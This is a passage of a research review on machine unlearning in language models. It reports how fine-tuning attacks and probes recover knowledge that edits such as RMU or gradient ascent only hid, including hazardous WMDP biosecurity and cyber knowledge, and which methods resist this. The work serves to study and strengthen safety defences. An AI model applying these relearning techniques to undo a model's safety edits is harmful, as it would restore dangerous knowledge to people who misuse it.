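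The test used Llama 3 8B and three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. The chosen settings lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5 percent. After fine-tuning, accuracy on facts from the model's main training returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. Most of the knowledge was still there, even allowing for the lucky guesses included in that figure. For example, if the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, 88 percent of that would be 52.8 percent, which keeps about 79 percent of the original's lead over guessing.

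By contrast, recovery was below 35 percent for two of the three methods when the facts were invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Benchmarks such as TOFU and LACUNA also use recently added knowledge, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is for older knowledge.

To check that the test detects hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and fine-tuning on other birthdays raised it to 83, a high recovery that shows the knowledge had been hidden. But the test could miss facts if an edit had hidden each one separately in a different part of the network, so low recovery does not prove that knowledge is gone.

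### Newer methods on the same test

Some later methods do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions before and after the fine-tuning attack.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: before attack | Cyber: after attack | Bio: MMLU | Bio: before attack | Bio: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
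| Unedited | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

After the attack, the model edited with RMU regained 91 percent of its original above-chance accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. The model edited with the last method regained 20 percent. RMU also lowered MMLU scores far more here than it did on Zephyr-7B in earlier tests, so these may not be its best settings.

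MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers until their outputs on the text to be forgotten no longer point in their original direction. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduces CIR. Before each training step, CIR removes the most common directions from a layer's input activations and output gradients, so that the step depends mainly on what is specific to the fact.

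Sondej and Yang tried filtering single weights before they settled on directions. In one example, they unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France while trying to spare the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The harm to the Madrid fact was 33 percent as large as the intended effect when they blocked individual weights, and 5 percent as large when they blocked whole rows and columns. They found even rows and columns too coarse, and attributed this to superposition.

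MCU, Xiao and colleagues' own addition, is based on a simplified model of relearning. In that model, an attack of T steps reverses about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations along it and c is a constant. An attack that reverses 90 percent of the change along a direction with variance 100 reverses only about 2 percent along one with variance 1. MCU therefore removes the high-variance directions before it computes the unlearning loss. After the attack, cybersecurity accuracy was 31.6 percent with MCU and 37.6 percent when random directions were removed instead, so the choice of directions matters. But adding MCU to plain RMU lowered accuracy after the attack only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent, so variance can't be the whole explanation.

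### Why sparing other features favours hiding

Overlap between features makes an edit more likely to hide its target than to remove it. In the example with three keys 120 degrees apart, no linear edit can remove B and leave A and C intact. But if each key has its own readout followed by a ReLU, B's readout is 1 when B is active alone, and lowering its bias by 1 reduces it to 0 without changing the readouts for A and C. Training that penalizes B's output and any harm to A and C will therefore tend to lower this bias. B's direction stays in the activations, so raising the bias again undoes the edit.

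Samanta and colleagues tested this in their small autoencoder, using 100 models in which A and B point in opposite directions. They held the encoder fixed, trained the decoder to suppress B, and then restored only B's bias to its earlier value. They used AUROC (the AUC of the LACUNA tests) to measure how well B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.505, close to chance, to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete, since B's output detected only 35.5 percent of the inputs containing B at a threshold with about 1 percent false alarms.

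The test needs inputs without B because a larger output alone can look like recovery. A second repair, which took the absolute value of B's suppressed score, also made the output large, but the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than chance. A pushes the score further below zero than B does, so the repaired output responded more strongly to A.

Restoring the bias no longer helped when the encoder was also trained. In a matched set of 30 models, restoring it gave an AUROC of 0.820 with the encoder fixed and 0.501 with the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder.

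Samanta and colleagues investigated what had weakened B by unfreezing the encoder in the suppressed models and training different outputs separately. B's direction started with a length of 0.200.

| What they trained | Final length of B's direction |
|---|---|
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B always absent | 0.200 |
| B's output only | 0.176 |

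Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's direction almost to nothing. In these models B is independent of the other features, so anything that leaks from B into their outputs is noise. If B has variance σ² and leaks into another output with strength k, it adds k²σ² to that output's expected squared error. Halving the length of B's direction cuts this extra error to a quarter, so training keeps shrinking the direction. When B is absent from the inputs, it adds no noise, so its direction stays the same.

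This explanation holds only if B is useless to the other outputs. If the retained knowledge relied on B, as harmless virology relies on some of the knowledge an attacker needs, the same training would tend to preserve B. Related knowledge may therefore be harder to remove and more likely to be damaged, though the experiment did not include related features.

Some information about B remained even after its feature shrank. Samanta and colleagues trained probes, which are separate predictors, to detect B from the hidden activations. After the model was trained on the other outputs, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.508, where 0.5 is chance, but that of a more flexible probe based on decision trees fell only from 0.931 to 0.718. Adding a little noise to the activations lowered the flexible probe's AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining information was fragile.

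### Hidden knowledge in language models

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that models stopped expressing knowledge long before they stopped representing it. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the other rules, but could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

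The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data, much as B was absent from the data in the autoencoder run that left its direction unchanged, so training did not systematically remove their representations. Random movement of the weights eventually erased them. The time to suppress a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose its representation was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Tripling the rate therefore made suppression three times as fast and the loss of representation nine times as fast.

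Luo and colleagues saw the same order in a model trained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but a little French text restored the language immediately until about step 100. Later, relearning became much harder. This was ordinary fine-tuning on narrower data, so the timings may not hold for methods that directly target the knowledge to be removed.

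Such methods also leave knowledge behind. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's output can reveal nothing about an answer while its last hidden layer contains a lot of information about it. If moving the activations along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the predicted probabilities don't change, so information stored along that direction doesn't affect the output.

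They then trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80 percent of a forget set and tested it on the rest. One question from MUSE asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a party. After negative preference optimization the model answered 2004, but the matrix trained on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had appeared to remove knowledge well in earlier tests, which used linear probes to choose among fixed options, but generating free text with the new matrices recovered much more. Some of the answers could be good guesses, since on TOFU, for example, training questions about an author can help with test questions about the same author. The right baseline would be a model that was never trained on the forget set.

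Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's contribution to an answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. After the models unlearned facts about celebrities, the neurons that had contributed positively to an answer mostly still did, while others had begun to contribute negatively. Their method, SSIUU, penalizes these new negative contributions. They fine-tuned each edited 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from zero to 68 percent in the model edited with gradient ascent, 53 percent with RMU and 15 percent with SSIUU. They treat 33 percent as the level of random guessing, so scores below that need not mean that any knowledge returned.

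### Networks with readable weights

Nobody can tell from a language model's weights whether a fact is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks where this kind of check is possible. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)" and outputs whether any clause is true. The first layer's weights show which neurons detect which clause, so a clause can stand in for a piece of knowledge.

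They removed one or two target clauses with gradient ascent, task arithmetic or distillation, while keeping the network able to detect the others. Distillation here trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the old one on data without the target. They then fine-tuned each edited network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives the median number of epochs until the network again detected the target in 80 percent of cases, with the share of runs that reached that level in brackets.

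| Method | Training on the target | Training on other clauses | Training on other clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (100%) | 37 (46%) | 25 (83%) |
| Task arithmetic | 10 (100%) | 14 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| Distillation | 17 (100%) | never | 59 (6%) |

Gradient ascent had barely changed the encoding. The cosine distance between the old and new weights for the clause was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. This small change was enough to suppress the clause, and an equally small one restored it.

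Training on other clauses sometimes restored the target too, and did so more often when the clauses shared variables. To test whether this was chance, with any small disturbance undoing the edit, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction of the weight changes during recovery with the direction of the original edit. After task arithmetic, on average at least 96 percent of the movement from unrelated training ran parallel to the edit. Random movement would give about 42 percent for clauses of four variables, and less for longer ones. Training on the other clauses evidently moved the shared weights back to where they had been.

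Distillation resisted relearning much better. Even training on a mix of all the clauses, including the target, did not restore the target within 60 epochs. The cosine distance of about 1 is weaker evidence of removal, because a network that starts from random weights would score about 1 even if it had learned the clause in different neurons. Kodama and colleagues also suggest that the new network may have settled into an encoding with little room for more clauses. If so, some of its resistance comes from difficulty in learning anything new.

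*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies distillation to language models that have undergone unlearning. The student models start from random weights and train for as many steps as the original models did, so distillation loses much of the compute savings that make unlearning attractive compared with retraining.

### Reporting damage together with relearning

An edit that does little collateral damage may be precise or shallow, and a damage score doesn't distinguish the two. In the autoencoder, suppressing B with the encoder fixed didn't harm the other outputs, but it was easy to reverse. The CIR edits to Llama 3.1 8B also did almost no damage, yet they were among the hardest to reverse.

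Heavy damage to a model doesn't show that knowledge was thoroughly removed, either. Sondej and Yang compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Knowledge removed before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent generally stayed removed, while knowledge removed later usually came back. They argue that damaging edits break general features that the target knowledge shares with harmless knowledge. The attacker's data also relies on those features, so fine-tuning on it repairs them and restores the target knowledge. They found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models.

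*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this account. Gradient ascent on a 6-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 65.4 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 54.0 percent on the retain set. Fine-tuning once on the forget set restored both almost to their original levels. Xu and colleagues classified forgetting by whether it was reversible and whether it damaged retained knowledge, and they rarely found irreversible forgetting without damage. However, fine-tuning on the forgotten text may partly reteach the knowledge, a problem that Deeb and Roger's test avoids.

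Comparing an edited model's answers with those of a retrained one does not show whether knowledge was removed or only hidden. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that two classifiers with identical outputs but different internal features can disagree after a single training step on their last layer. In the paper's image classifiers, the mismatch between an edited network's features and a retrained one's predicted how far the two would diverge during relearning.

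Methods that otherwise look equal can have different relearning results, as PISCES and RMU did on Llama and as MemFlex and OracleGrad did on email addresses in LACUNA's 7-billion-parameter model.
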